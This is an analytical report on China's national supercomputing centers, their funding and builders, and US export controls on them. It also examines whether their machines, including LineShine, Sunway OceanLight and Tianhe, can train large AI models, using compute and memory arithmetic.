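# China's national supercomputing centers and their role in AI training

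## China's national supercomputing centers and what AI training asks of a computer

China's national supercomputing centers are state-run facilities, designated by the Ministry of Science and Technology, that provide machine time to universities, government departments and companies. The first, in the northern port city of Tianjin, dates from 2009, and there are now about ten. Four of their machines have led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers submitted by their owners. Xinhua reporter 陈 (2026) lists them in *“超算+智算”助中国超算性能时隔九年再登全球第一*: Tianhe-1 in November 2010, Tianhe-2 from 2013 to 2015, Sunway TaihuLight in 2016 and 2017, and LineShine, in Shenzhen, in June 2026.

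Engineers designed most of these machines to simulate physical systems such as the atmosphere or an earthquake, but the centers now also offer them for artificial intelligence. When the Guangzhou center unveiled its Tianhe Xingyi system in December 2023, it named training large AI models among the expected uses, according to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023). 陈 lists large-model inference (running a finished model) among LineShine's uses, but not training.

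Outside the national centers, Chinese AI developers get their computing mostly from commercial clouds or their own companies' clusters, and US export rules limit the chips that both can buy. Several of the centers are also on the US Entity List, which bars exports to them without a license, and their largest new machines use processors designed in China. Such a machine would be valuable if it could train a large model, so it matters whether the centers are a meaningful source of AI compute outside the commercial clouds.

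### The title and the centers that hold it

A center gains national status in stages. For Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, the ministry approved construction in April 2019, Zhengzhou University did most of the building, and experts inspected the result in December 2020. The ministry then accepted the inspection and added the center to its list of national centers, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021). Published dates for centers often disagree because some count from approval and others from the day a machine started.

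The fullest survey from outside China comes from Japan's science ministry, 文部科学省 (2025), which worked mostly from the centers' own websites. It needs correcting in places. It dates Zhengzhou to 2016, three years before the approval, and gives Tianhe-2 a peak speed of 10.07 petaflop/s, a tenth of the 100.7 on record at the TOP500. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. A petaflop/s is 10^15 of them per second, an exaflop/s 10^18.)

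| City | Dates | Who runs it | Main machines and stated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Approved 2009 | City government and National University of Defense Technology | Tianhe-1A, 4.7 petaflop/s; a newer Tianhe system with about 15,000 processors |
| Shenzhen | Approved 2009, opened 2011 | The center itself, with provincial and city backing | LineShine, 2,736 petaflop/s |
| Changsha | Founded 2010, opened 2014 | Hunan University | Tianhe system of 2022, 200 petaflop/s |
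| Jinan | Founded 2011 | The center itself, with provincial and city backing | Sunway BlueLight, 1.07 petaflop/s |
| Guangzhou | Founded 2011 | Sun Yat-sen University and National University of Defense Technology | Tianhe-2A, 100.7 petaflop/s; Tianhe Xingyi |
| Wuxi | Founded 2016 | Tsinghua University | Sunway TaihuLight, 125.4 petaflop/s |
| Zhengzhou | Approved 2019, accepted by early 2021 | Zhengzhou University | Songshan, 100 petaflop/s |
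| Kunshan | Accepted 2020 | – | 300 petaflop/s |
| Chengdu | 2020 or later | – | 100 petaflop/s |
| Xi'an | 2020 or later | – | – |

The speeds for Kunshan and Chengdu are the least reliable entries, because Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology copied them from a public code repository. The location of OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, is also uncertain. The Japanese survey lists it in Wuxi, but this is an estimate because the machine's developers have not disclosed its location.

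Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019) counted six centers in July 2019. Zhengzhou then became the seventh and Kunshan the eighth. The equipment maker Huawei puts the total at ten, including Xi'an, and Shaanxi Provincial Government's *National Supercomputing Center in Xi'an partners with DeepSeek* (2025) confirms that the Xi'an center was operating by February 2025. Ten is the best-supported number, but it comes from a vendor's article rather than a ministry roster. It may already be too low, because Huawei mentions many more centers in planning.

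### Who pays and who builds

National, provincial and city governments share the cost of the centers. National research programs funded the development of Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight, while provinces and cities pay much of the cost of buildings and later machines. Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center* lists the founders of the Guangzhou center as the Guangdong provincial government, the city, the National University of Defense Technology and Sun Yat-sen, with support from the ministry. In Changsha, the Tianhe system that started in October 2022 was a key provincial construction project, according to Hunan Provincial Government's *Next-generation "Tianhe" Supercomputing System Starts Operation in Changsha* (2022). Japan's education and science ministry (文部科学省) puts the cost of building the Changsha center at more than 700 million yuan. Its figure for Jinan is 10.8 billion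 yuan, but that covers a whole science park with 690,000 square meters of floor space, so it is a poor guide to the price of a computer.

Local governments that fund supercomputing centers have expectations about how they are used. Henan's infrastructure plan set a target of keeping at least 70% of Zhengzhou's computing resources in use. Chinese supercomputing researchers also complained in 2018 that centers struggled to find the money to operate their machines. A center in that position probably does best with many paying customers. Giving one customer most of the machine for three months is harder to justify when the province also wants the center to serve its hospitals and factories.

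Three groups have designed most of the large machines. One, the National University of Defense Technology, belongs to the Chinese military. It builds the Tianhe line and supplied the centers in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou. Another, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, builds the Sunway line. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜*, the national ranking by 孙, 袁 and colleagues (2018), lists it as the developer of TaihuLight, and TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan* lists it as the developer of BlueLight. In 2011, BlueLight ran on a Chinese processor, while the Tianhe machines still relied on American ones.

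The third group is Sugon, a Beijing server maker affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Yicai Global. Sugon built Nebulae, Shenzhen's first large machine, from ordinary x86 processors and Nvidia GPUs. It later supplied Songshan, in Zhengzhou, with accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, that do the heavy arithmetic alongside an ordinary processor. Sugon has shareholders, but it also has close ties to the state. Its chairman, Li Jun, also heads a national research center for high-performance computers. In July 2026, he and Henan's governor opened the Zhengzhou core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-sponsored platform that sells computing time from many centers (赵, 2026, *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*).

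From 2016 to 2018, all three groups built prototypes for exascale machines under a national program that was meant to produce two of the three designs at full size by the end of 2020. LineShine came later and doesn't fit neatly into any of the three lines. Its TOP500 entry lists the manufacturer as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood identifies as the Shenzhen center's cloud-services arm. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits a team under Professor Lu Yutong. Lu had earlier been deputy chief designer of Tianhe-1 and Tianhe-2, according to Li (2019), so at least some of the design experience came from the Tianhe line.

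LineShine, in Shenzhen, provides most of the listed computing performance at China's supercomputing centers. On the Chinese TOP100 ranking of November 2026, the centers held 38.49% of total performance and LineShine alone held 36%, according to 赵 (2026), in *2026中国高性能计算机TOP100榜单发布*. The remaining two and a half percentage points or so came mostly from TaihuLight and Tianhe-2. The ranking somewhat understates the centers' performance because the developers of the newest Tianhe and Sunway systems do not submit them under their names, but any assessment of the centers as a group still depends heavily on LineShine.

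The ministry has also tied some centers directly to AI. In July 2023 it approved nine public AI computing platforms and sixteen more in preparatory status. 郑州晚报 (2023) reported that one of the sixteen uses the Zhengzhou center as its base.

### How training differs from simulating physics

A simulation of the atmosphere divides the air into a grid of cells and computes, at each time step, how the wind, pressure and temperature in each cell respond to the cells around it. A neural network is a long chain of matrix multiplications, and the entries of the matrices, called parameters, can number in the billions. To train a language model, a computer feeds it a batch of text split into fragments called tokens and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. The computer then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjusts all of them slightly, and repeats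 the process with the next batch.

The most visible difference between simulation and AI training is the number formats they use. Small errors in a simulation can build up over many steps, so physicists mostly use FP64, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about sixteen decimal digits. Training tolerates much less precision, and developers do most of it in 16 bits or fewer. FP16 keeps about three decimal digits but covers a narrow range, so very small values can become zero. BF16 is less precise than FP16 but has the same range as the 32-bit format FP32, and it has become the usual choice for large models.

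Chip designers can fit many more 16-bit arithmetic units than 64-bit units into the same area. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, has a 16-bit peak of about 989 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), nearly 15 times its FP64 peak of about 67 teraflop/s. A processor without these extra 16-bit units gains far less from switching to 16 bits, so its place in an FP64 ranking overstates its usefulness for AI. A speed given in exaflop/s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format.

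Grid simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, as in AI training, takes about 2n^3 operations on 3n^2 numbers, counting both inputs and the result. When n is 4,096, that is about 2,700 operations per number. Training can therefore keep a chip busier than most physics simulations do, provided the chip has enough fast memory close to its arithmetic units.

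Memory capacity is often the tighter constraint. In a common training setup, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment), and 12 for an FP32 copy and two running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

So even a modest model has to spread over several chips, which loads the network between them. A processor running a weather model mainly swaps values at the edge of its patch with its neighbors. In the simplest form of parallel training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and reads different text, and all the groups must average their gradients at every step. A model with 7 billion parameters produces 14 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients per copy. Larger models also need their matrices split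 across chips, which exchange partial results inside every layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, adds more traffic because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold the right parameters.

Software is a separate obstacle, and perhaps the hardest to overcome. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a toolkit that can use libraries tuned over many years when it runs on Nvidia chips. A center with its own processors needs a fast version of every operation that a model uses. Lafayette writes in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight* that TaihuLight's engineers tried to keep changes to existing programs small, but that programs designed for GPUs proved "significantly more challenging". Nearly all large-model software is designed for GPUs.

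A large training run keeps thousands of accelerators in step for weeks or months. Some well-known supercomputer runs are much shorter. Tianhe-2 screened 35 million candidate drug molecules against the Ebola virus in 20 hours, and because each molecule was screened independently, a failed processor interrupted only its own share of the work. In a training run, if each of 10,000 accelerators fails once in five years on average, one fails about every four and a half hours. Without special precautions, each failure stops the whole run, which then restarts from its last saved copy. The center has to supply spare parts, fast storage for the copies, and a scheduling policy that lets one user hold a large part of the machine for the whole run.

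### Counting the arithmetic

Peak performance is the speed a computer's chips could reach if they never idled, while sustained performance is the speed a real program achieves, which varies enormously by program. LineShine's FP64 peak is 2,736 petaflop/s. It sustained 2,198 petaflop/s, or 80% of peak, on HPL, the test used for the TOP500 ranking, which involves solving a dense system of equations. On HPCG, which uses sparse equations and depends mainly on memory speed, TOP500 lists 22 petaflop/s, or 0.8% of peak. Scientific programs often fall between these two percentages. On TaihuLight, a prize-winning simulation of the atmosphere sustained 7.95 petaflop/s in 2016, about 6% of peak, and an earthquake simulation reached 18.9 petaflop/s in 2017, about 15%.

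For AI training there is a simple way to estimate how much arithmetic a model needs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4, because the computer has to calculate gradients for both the inputs and the parameters of each layer. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text but is usually a small share of the total in large models. For an MoE model, N is the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses.

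Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of a machine's peak that goes into this strictly necessary arithmetic:

MFU = (6 × N × tokens processed per second) / peak FLOP/s

MFU must be calculated from the machine's peak speed for the number format in use. It excludes arithmetic that a program repeats to save memory, so a machine can be busy and still have a low MFU.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A machine with 1,000 accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 300 teraflop/s, has a total peak of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If it processes 2.86 million tokens per second, it performs 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s of necessary arithmetic, an MFU of 40%, which is respectable on Nvidia hardware. The run then takes about 700,000 seconds, or eight days. At an MFU of 10%, it would take 32 days. An MoE model with 100 billion total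 parameters and 7 billion active would need the same arithmetic but about 1.6 terabytes of memory instead of 112 gigabytes, and it would probably run at a lower MFU because of the extra traffic.

### What would make the centers a meaningful channel

For the centers to matter to AI training, their combined peak 16-bit performance has to be large enough, relative to commercial clusters, that adding or removing it would change what Chinese developers can train. The thousand-accelerator machine in the example is useful for research, but at 40% MFU it would need more than two and a half years to train a model using 10^25 FLOP, an amount of compute that leading developers had exceeded by 2024.

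A large machine must also be able to train large models at a tolerable MFU, across thousands of processors, for the length of a full run. A short experiment can show that the software works and how fast it runs. A finished model that people choose to use is much stronger evidence that the machine can do this, because producing one also requires solving the problems of memory, failures and scheduling.

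Access depends more on policy than on engineering. Developers from outside the center need to get a large share of the machine at a price they can afford and keep it until the training run ends. Thousands of small accounts for students and local firms may serve the public well without giving anyone enough computing power to train a large model.

The last test is whether a center's capacity is independent of the commercial clouds. If a state platform sells time on servers that a company owns and would have rented out anyway, that capacity is still commercial. If a center's processors come from the same scarce production lines as commercial AI chips, each one may displace a chip that a cloud company would have bought, in which case the center adds little to the national total. Sugon is both a company and a state partner in Zhengzhou, which makes it hard to separate state capacity from commercial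 capacity there.

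## US trade records: what the centers were barred from buying

Since 2015 the United States has restricted what China's supercomputing centers may buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes each change in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, with the names, a reason and a license policy. Its main instrument is the Entity List, whose license requirement covers software, technology and goods, including ordinary server processors. An interagency committee adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. To add an organization, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", not proof, that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

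Four documents matter most for the centers.

| In force from | Who or what it covers | Stated ground | Policy on license applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | "Nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| June 24, 2019 | Sugon; Higon and two Chengdu Haiguang chip companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Exascale computing with military users or owners | Presumption of denial |
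| April 8, 2021 | Centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; Tianjin Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Support for the military, its modernization or weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |
| October 21, 2022 | Any large supercomputer in China; foreign-made goods for 28 organizations already on the list | Military modernization, weapons design, surveillance | Presumption of denial, with a few exceptions |

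### The listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states the case against the defense university and the three centers in two sentences. The university had used American multicore processors, boards and coprocessors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and US officials believed that the two machines were used for nuclear weapons work. The bureau published no evidence for this belief. It said it would review license applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial for the seven other names in the notice, from Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. The supply most at risk was Intel's, because Tianhe-2 ran entirely on Intel chips.

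In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions from supercomputing sites to the organizations that build the machines. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identified Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and the defense university as the three organizations leading China's exascale effort. The Jiangnan institute belongs to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the Jiangnan institute also designed TaihuLight's core chips. Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military customers.

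The other three companies listed in 2019 are part of a chip business that Sugon controls through Higon, often spelled Hygon. One of them designs x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, and CGTN reported that Higon had set up two companies with AMD. The bureau did not mention AMD in its reasons. The listing still meant that AMD needed a license, which it would probably not get, to pass on anything more, though the Chinese partners kept the designs they already held.

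The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added four more centers, along with chip designers for two of the three lines. Phytium designs processors for Tianhe machines. Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai design center, which also goes by Shenwei Micro, belong to the Sunway line ("Shenwei" is the Chinese name for Sunway). Chip designers need American design software and a factory that can make their chips more than they need finished American processors, so this listing threatened the centers' supply of domestic processors as well as imported ones. The bureau accused all seven organizations of supporting military actors, military modernization "and/or" weapons of mass destruction, wording that leaves open which charge applies to which organization.

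The bureau's 2021 notice recorded "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as an alias of the Shenzhen center, and the TOP500 now lists the company of that name as LineShine's manufacturer. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), by TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra, dates the start of hardware development to 2023, so the center was already under a presumption of denial when it began work on the machine.

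The public evidence of military ties is much stronger for the builders than for the centers. The defense university, which co-founded the Guangzhou center, and the Jiangnan institute both belong to the military. For university-run centers such as Wuxi and Zhengzhou, the bureau published only the general accusation. In 2022 it added that facilities of this type help design stealth technology, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, but it again did not link any project to a particular center.

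### The 2022 rule on supercomputers

A list of named centers misses any new center that opens under a new name, and US rules do not automatically cover a chip that a foreign factory makes for a Chinese designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) addressed both problems.

The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic meters, the volume of a 390-square-meter hall with a three-meter ceiling. A seller needs a license for specified chips and computers if it knows they will go into such a machine in China or be used to build, maintain or repair one. The usual license exceptions, including the one for replacement parts, do not apply.

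Four of LineShine's roughly 90 cabinets would pass the FP64 threshold. So would about 1,500 Nvidia H100s, so the definition covers large commercial AI clusters as well as state supercomputers. It sets no threshold for the 16-bit arithmetic typical of AI training.

The bureau covered foreign factories through its foreign direct product rules. These apply US law to a chip made outside the United States if the chip, or major equipment in the plant that made it, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. One rule applies to supercomputers in general and another to 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including all seven listed centers, Phytium, Sugon and the Sunway designers. The bureau explained that ordinary controls would miss many supercomputer parts built on US technology because they "are not produced in the United States". The same document restricted exports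 of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which affects Chinese factories that might take over making the chips.

None of the four documents names the centers in Kunshan, Chengdu or Xi'an, but the supercomputer rule could still apply to them. If the poorly sourced speeds for Kunshan and Chengdu are FP64 peaks, each machine is fast enough to be covered, provided it also fits within the rule's volume limit.

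The bureau expected only five additional license applications a year from its controls on supercomputer and chip-factory uses, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on advanced chips. Presumably it thought few sellers would apply. The thresholds and review policies described here are from the original October 2022 chip rules, which the US has since revised.

After the 2022 rules, the centers faced tighter restrictions than the commercial clouds. An unlisted cloud company could still buy foreign chips below the new performance limits, at least for a smaller installation, but a listed center needed a license for any American processor. Any large AI capacity the centers have added since their listing must therefore use Chinese chips, unless a supplier obtained a license or broke the law.

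### The Intel upgrade that Tianhe-2 did not get

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, originally used Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators. Its designers planned to roughly double its peak of 54.9 petaflop/s. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* gives a target of 110 petaflop/s, to be reached during 2015 with more of the same parts. But Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, reports that the designers wanted Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi.

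In August 2014, six months before the first listing, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for supercomputing projects with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied and the department refused, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel did not name Tianhe-2 in the statement CIO quoted, but the Tianhe-2 upgrade needed these chips. Inspur was not among the organizations listed the following February. The department could evidently stop a sale by writing to the seller, so the Entity List alone understates what the department blocked.

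A few months after the listing, Lu Yutong, then director of the Guangzhou center, presented a replacement, the Matrix-2000, at a conference in Frankfurt. The defense university had developed this accelerator from its work on digital signal processors, chips more common in radar and video equipment. The trade publication The Next Platform reported from the conference that the new chips would arrive in 2016 and that the old Xeons would stay as host processors.

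The upgrade took longer than that. In September 2017 it was about a quarter complete, and the university hoped to finish by November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017), which drew on a report by Dongarra. The full design had 35,584 Matrix-2000s and as many Intel processors, for a peak of 94.97 petaflop/s. The Matrix-2000s, at 2.4576 teraflop/s each, provided about 92% of that peak. Dongarra judged the Matrix-2000 about level with Knights Landing and called it an impressive result for so short a time.

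The refusal thus cost the Guangzhou center roughly two years. It did not keep the machine far below its intended speed.

### Whether the controls caused self-reliance

According to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017), the Matrix-2000 "came into being because" the United States had halted shipments of Xeon Phi. Dongarra counted about two years from the embargo to the finished replacement.

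The publication's own report from Frankfurt fits poorly with this. Lu said there that the university had been working with digital signal processors for some years. She gave the new chip's FP64 speed as about 2.4 teraflop/s, the same speed it delivered in 2017. Large processors usually take several years to design, so a chip whose specifications were settled a few months after the listing must have been in development before it. The refusal probably determined where the chip would be installed. Without the refusal, the university would have installed Intel's accelerators as planned, and the Matrix-2000 might have remained a research project.

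Price may be part of the reason. TOP500 reported that Intel had discounted the parts for Tianhe-2 by nearly 70%, though some Intel staff disputed its information. A new domestic accelerator would have struggled to compete at that price, but the US government blocked Intel's sales to the centers.

The Sunway line is the best evidence that China's policy predated the US listings. TaihuLight, which followed BlueLight (2011), used Chinese processors throughout. It reached the top of the TOP500 only sixteen months after the first listing and three years before any Sunway organization appeared in these notices. Sugon, by contrast, kept building on x86, and its subsidiary worked with AMD until the 2019 listing put that partnership under a presumption of denial.

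China was already building its own supercomputer processors before 2015, but only the Sunway line relied on them for its largest machines. The controls pushed the Tianhe and Sugon lines away from American parts sooner than their designers had planned. It is less clear that this gave China faster computers in any particular year, because the Tianhe-2 upgrade was so late.

### Who designs and makes the newer chips

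Chinese developers often name the designer of a supercomputer chip but rarely the factory. The defense university told Dongarra that the Matrix-2000 was made in China and asked that the manufacturing process not be disclosed. Of the two exascale machines that followed, OceanLight uses a Sunway processor, and Tianhe-3 combines Phytium processors with a later Matrix accelerator. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, presumes that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced the chips on older technology, but he cites no document from a designer or SMIC.

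Even less is public about CNIS, or "China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer", a machine with about 45,000 accelerators. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes its parts as "CISC-based server processors" and "SIMT-based GPGPU accelerators", without naming a vendor. CISC is a family of processor designs that includes x86. The description would fit Hygon, but naming Hygon as the vendor is only a guess.

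LineShine's processor, the LX2, follows the Armv9 standard from the British company Arm, and the press often presents it as Huawei's work. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* calls the cores Huawei-designed. Morgan states that the Shenzhen center designed the chip with Huawei, "presumably" through its chip division HiSilicon, but gives no source. After the June 2026 ranking, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reported that the designer is unknown and attributed the Huawei claim to the market analysts Jon Peddie Research. Dongarra, who had unusually good access to technical material, credits the whole system to the center and Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center "with partners", and notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated".

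Circumstantial evidence suggests that Huawei designed the LX2. The project's first phase used 100 servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, according to PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors*. Physicists ran the code for *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) on the LX2 with the BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI, a library that passes messages between processors. The materials researchers who used CNIS and LineShine relied on the math library KML. Huawei developed all three products for Kunpeng. A compiler has to support a chip's particular instructions, so Huawei's engineers probably did at least some work on LineShine. But a company can supply software for a processor that somebody else designed, and neither Huawei nor the Shenzhen center has confirmed that Huawei designed the LX2.

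Tom's Hardware reasons by elimination that SMIC's 7-nanometer-class process is the obvious candidate for making the LX2, because Taiwan's TSMC cannot legally take the work and China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. This is plausible, but it assumes that the export controls held, so nobody can then use the LX2 as evidence that they did. The type of fast memory inside the LX2 package is also unknown. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, suspects that it is not conventional high-bandwidth memory and "could be an indigenous Chinese development".

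The common guess is that Huawei designs the LX2 and SMIC makes it. If so, LineShine depends more on the commercial AI industry than its state ownership suggests, because the LX2 would compete for SMIC's limited advanced production capacity with the AI accelerators Huawei sells to Chinese cloud companies.

### Supply and use after a listing

Goods can still reach an organization after its listing. The best evidence is the 2019 notice in which the bureau reported that the defense university had continued to procure items after 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses that were not on the list. If the name was meant as a disguise, it hid little, because "Guofang Keji" is Chinese for "defense science and technology". The bureau did not specify the items or their quantity, or estimate how much reached other listed organizations through resellers.

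The Intel processors already in Tianhe-2 stayed in service after its center was listed, and a center listed in 2021 could keep using any foreign accelerators it had bought before then. The notices and the rule show that new foreign chips would have needed a license. They do not list the hardware each center had, so they cannot rule out that a center had foreign chips.

The public record is weakest on what the machines do. In discussing an unrelated German company in the 2015 notice, the bureau explained that decisions to remove a name can rest on classified information that it may not publish. The accusations against the centers may rest on similar information, which outsiders cannot check. Even if the accusations are correct, a machine that runs weapons simulations can also screen drug molecules, as Tianhe-2 did. The bureau gave no figures for how the centers divide their time. In 2022 it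 cited AI as a reason for controlling supercomputers, but it did not accuse any of the seven centers of training a large model.

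## Chip and system specifications: Sunway, Tianhe, LineShine and CNIS

The four processors that matter most for AI training are the Sunway SW26010-Pro in OceanLight, the MT-3000 in Tianhe-3, the LX2 in LineShine and the unnamed accelerator in CNIS. All four do 16-bit arithmetic at least 2.5 times as fast as FP64. They differ more in how they move data from memory to the arithmetic units, and in how much of that movement the programmer has to manage. Most of these differences show up in the multiplication of large matrices, the main operation in training.

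### How much arithmetic each byte has to feed

No chip can hold two large matrices in its fastest memory, so programs multiply them in blocks. To compute a b × b block of the result, the chip repeatedly fetches b numbers from the first matrix and b from the second, multiplies each number from the first by each from the second, and adds the products to b² running totals that stay on the chip. Each round performs 2b² operations and, in a 16-bit format, reads 4b bytes from memory. That is b/2 operations per byte, so larger blocks need less memory traffic for the same work.

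Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte to stay busy:

operations needed per byte = peak FLOP/s ÷ bytes per second from memory

A chip with a ratio of 180 needs blocks of at least 360 by 360. With smaller blocks, the arithmetic units wait for data.

For a language model, the ratio is also roughly the number of tokens a chip must process each time it reads a layer's parameters, since the forward pass needs two operations per token for each two-byte parameter. A chip with a ratio of 180 should therefore process at least 180 tokens per read. Training batches often contain millions of tokens, which is more than enough for one chip, but spreading a batch over tens of thousands of chips can leave each with too few.

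### Sunway: 384 small memories

The SW26010-Pro has six core groups, linked by a ring network, each with one managing core and 64 computing cores in an 8-by-8 grid (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*). Each group also has its own 16 GB of DDR4, ordinary server memory, with a bandwidth of 51.2 GB/s, so the whole chip has 96 GB at 307.2 GB/s (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*).

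Each computing core has 256 KB of fast local memory. The older SW26010 in TaihuLight had only 64 KB per core and 136 GB/s of memory bandwidth per chip, according to *swCaffe* (2019), a paper on a deep-learning framework for that machine. The older chip's computing cores could exchange data only along their own row or column of the grid. The newer chip removes that restriction. It also lets programmers turn part of the local memory into an automatic cache, but for the best speed they usually still write the instructions that move each piece of data.

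A computing core working alone could not run at full speed. Because the chip's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is 180, the core would need a 360-by-360 block of running totals, which takes up 518 KB in FP32, twice its local memory. The 64 cores of a group have 16 MB between them, which is enough for a 1,024-by-1,024 block and the pieces of the input matrices, but they have to work together to use it.

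Liu and colleagues developed a way to do this for simulating quantum circuits. Each of the 64 cores first copies its piece of both matrices from main memory. The cores on one diagonal of the grid then broadcast their pieces of the first matrix along the columns, while those on the other diagonal broadcast their pieces of the second along the rows. Every core multiplies the two pieces it receives and adds the product to its part of the result. The cores repeat the steps until the block is complete, then write it back to main memory.

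With this method, a number crosses the slow link to main memory once and then travels around the grid. The gain in speed is modest. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) gives theoretical bandwidths of 460 GB/s between cores and 307 GB/s from main memory. But the gain was enough for Liu's team to reach over 90% of peak in FP32 on matrices of a suitable shape. When one input was very large and the other very small, memory bandwidth became the main limit.

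*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives this chip's peak speed as 13.8 teraflop/s in FP64 and 55.3 in FP16. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) gives an FP32 peak of only about 14. Moving a program from FP64 to FP32 therefore halves its memory traffic but gains no arithmetic speed. FP16 is four times as fast at peak, but its narrow range requires extra care in training.

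Even then, the gain applies only to matrix multiplication. When Guo and colleagues switched the neural networks in their flame simulation from FP32 to FP16, the matrix layers ran 4.24 times as fast, but the total time for the networks fell by only 29%. Most of the remaining time went to GELU, a function that the networks apply to every number between matrix multiplications and that many language models also use. GELU requires a hyperbolic tangent, and the Sunway chip has no special hardware for such functions. The team replaced the calculation with a lookup table in steps of 0.01 between −3 and 3. Sunway programmers have to make such fixes themselves, whereas Nvidia's engineers have usually already made them for Nvidia chips.

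The network between chips is oversubscribed by 16 to 3, with 48 links leading up to the rest of the machine for every 256 links from the nodes below. If all the nodes send data to distant parts of the machine at once, each gets at most about 19% of its own link's bandwidth. Averaging gradients across the whole machine runs into this limit, which weather models can often avoid.

Guo's team counted 102,400 nodes with one chip each, while Liu's team used 107,520 nodes in its largest run. The whole machine's FP16 peak is 5.7 exaflop/s using the first count and 5.9 using the second, a difference too small to affect any conclusion about training.

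### Tianhe: from the Matrix-2000 to the MT-3000

The Matrix-2000 replaced Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators in Tianhe-2. *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020) describes the original machine as having 16,000 nodes, each with two Xeon processors and three Xeon Phis. The Matrix-2000's 16-bit speed is unclear, but even at four times the FP64 rate, as on the Sunway chip, all 35,584 chips together would reach only 0.35 exaflop/s, about as much as 350 H100s.

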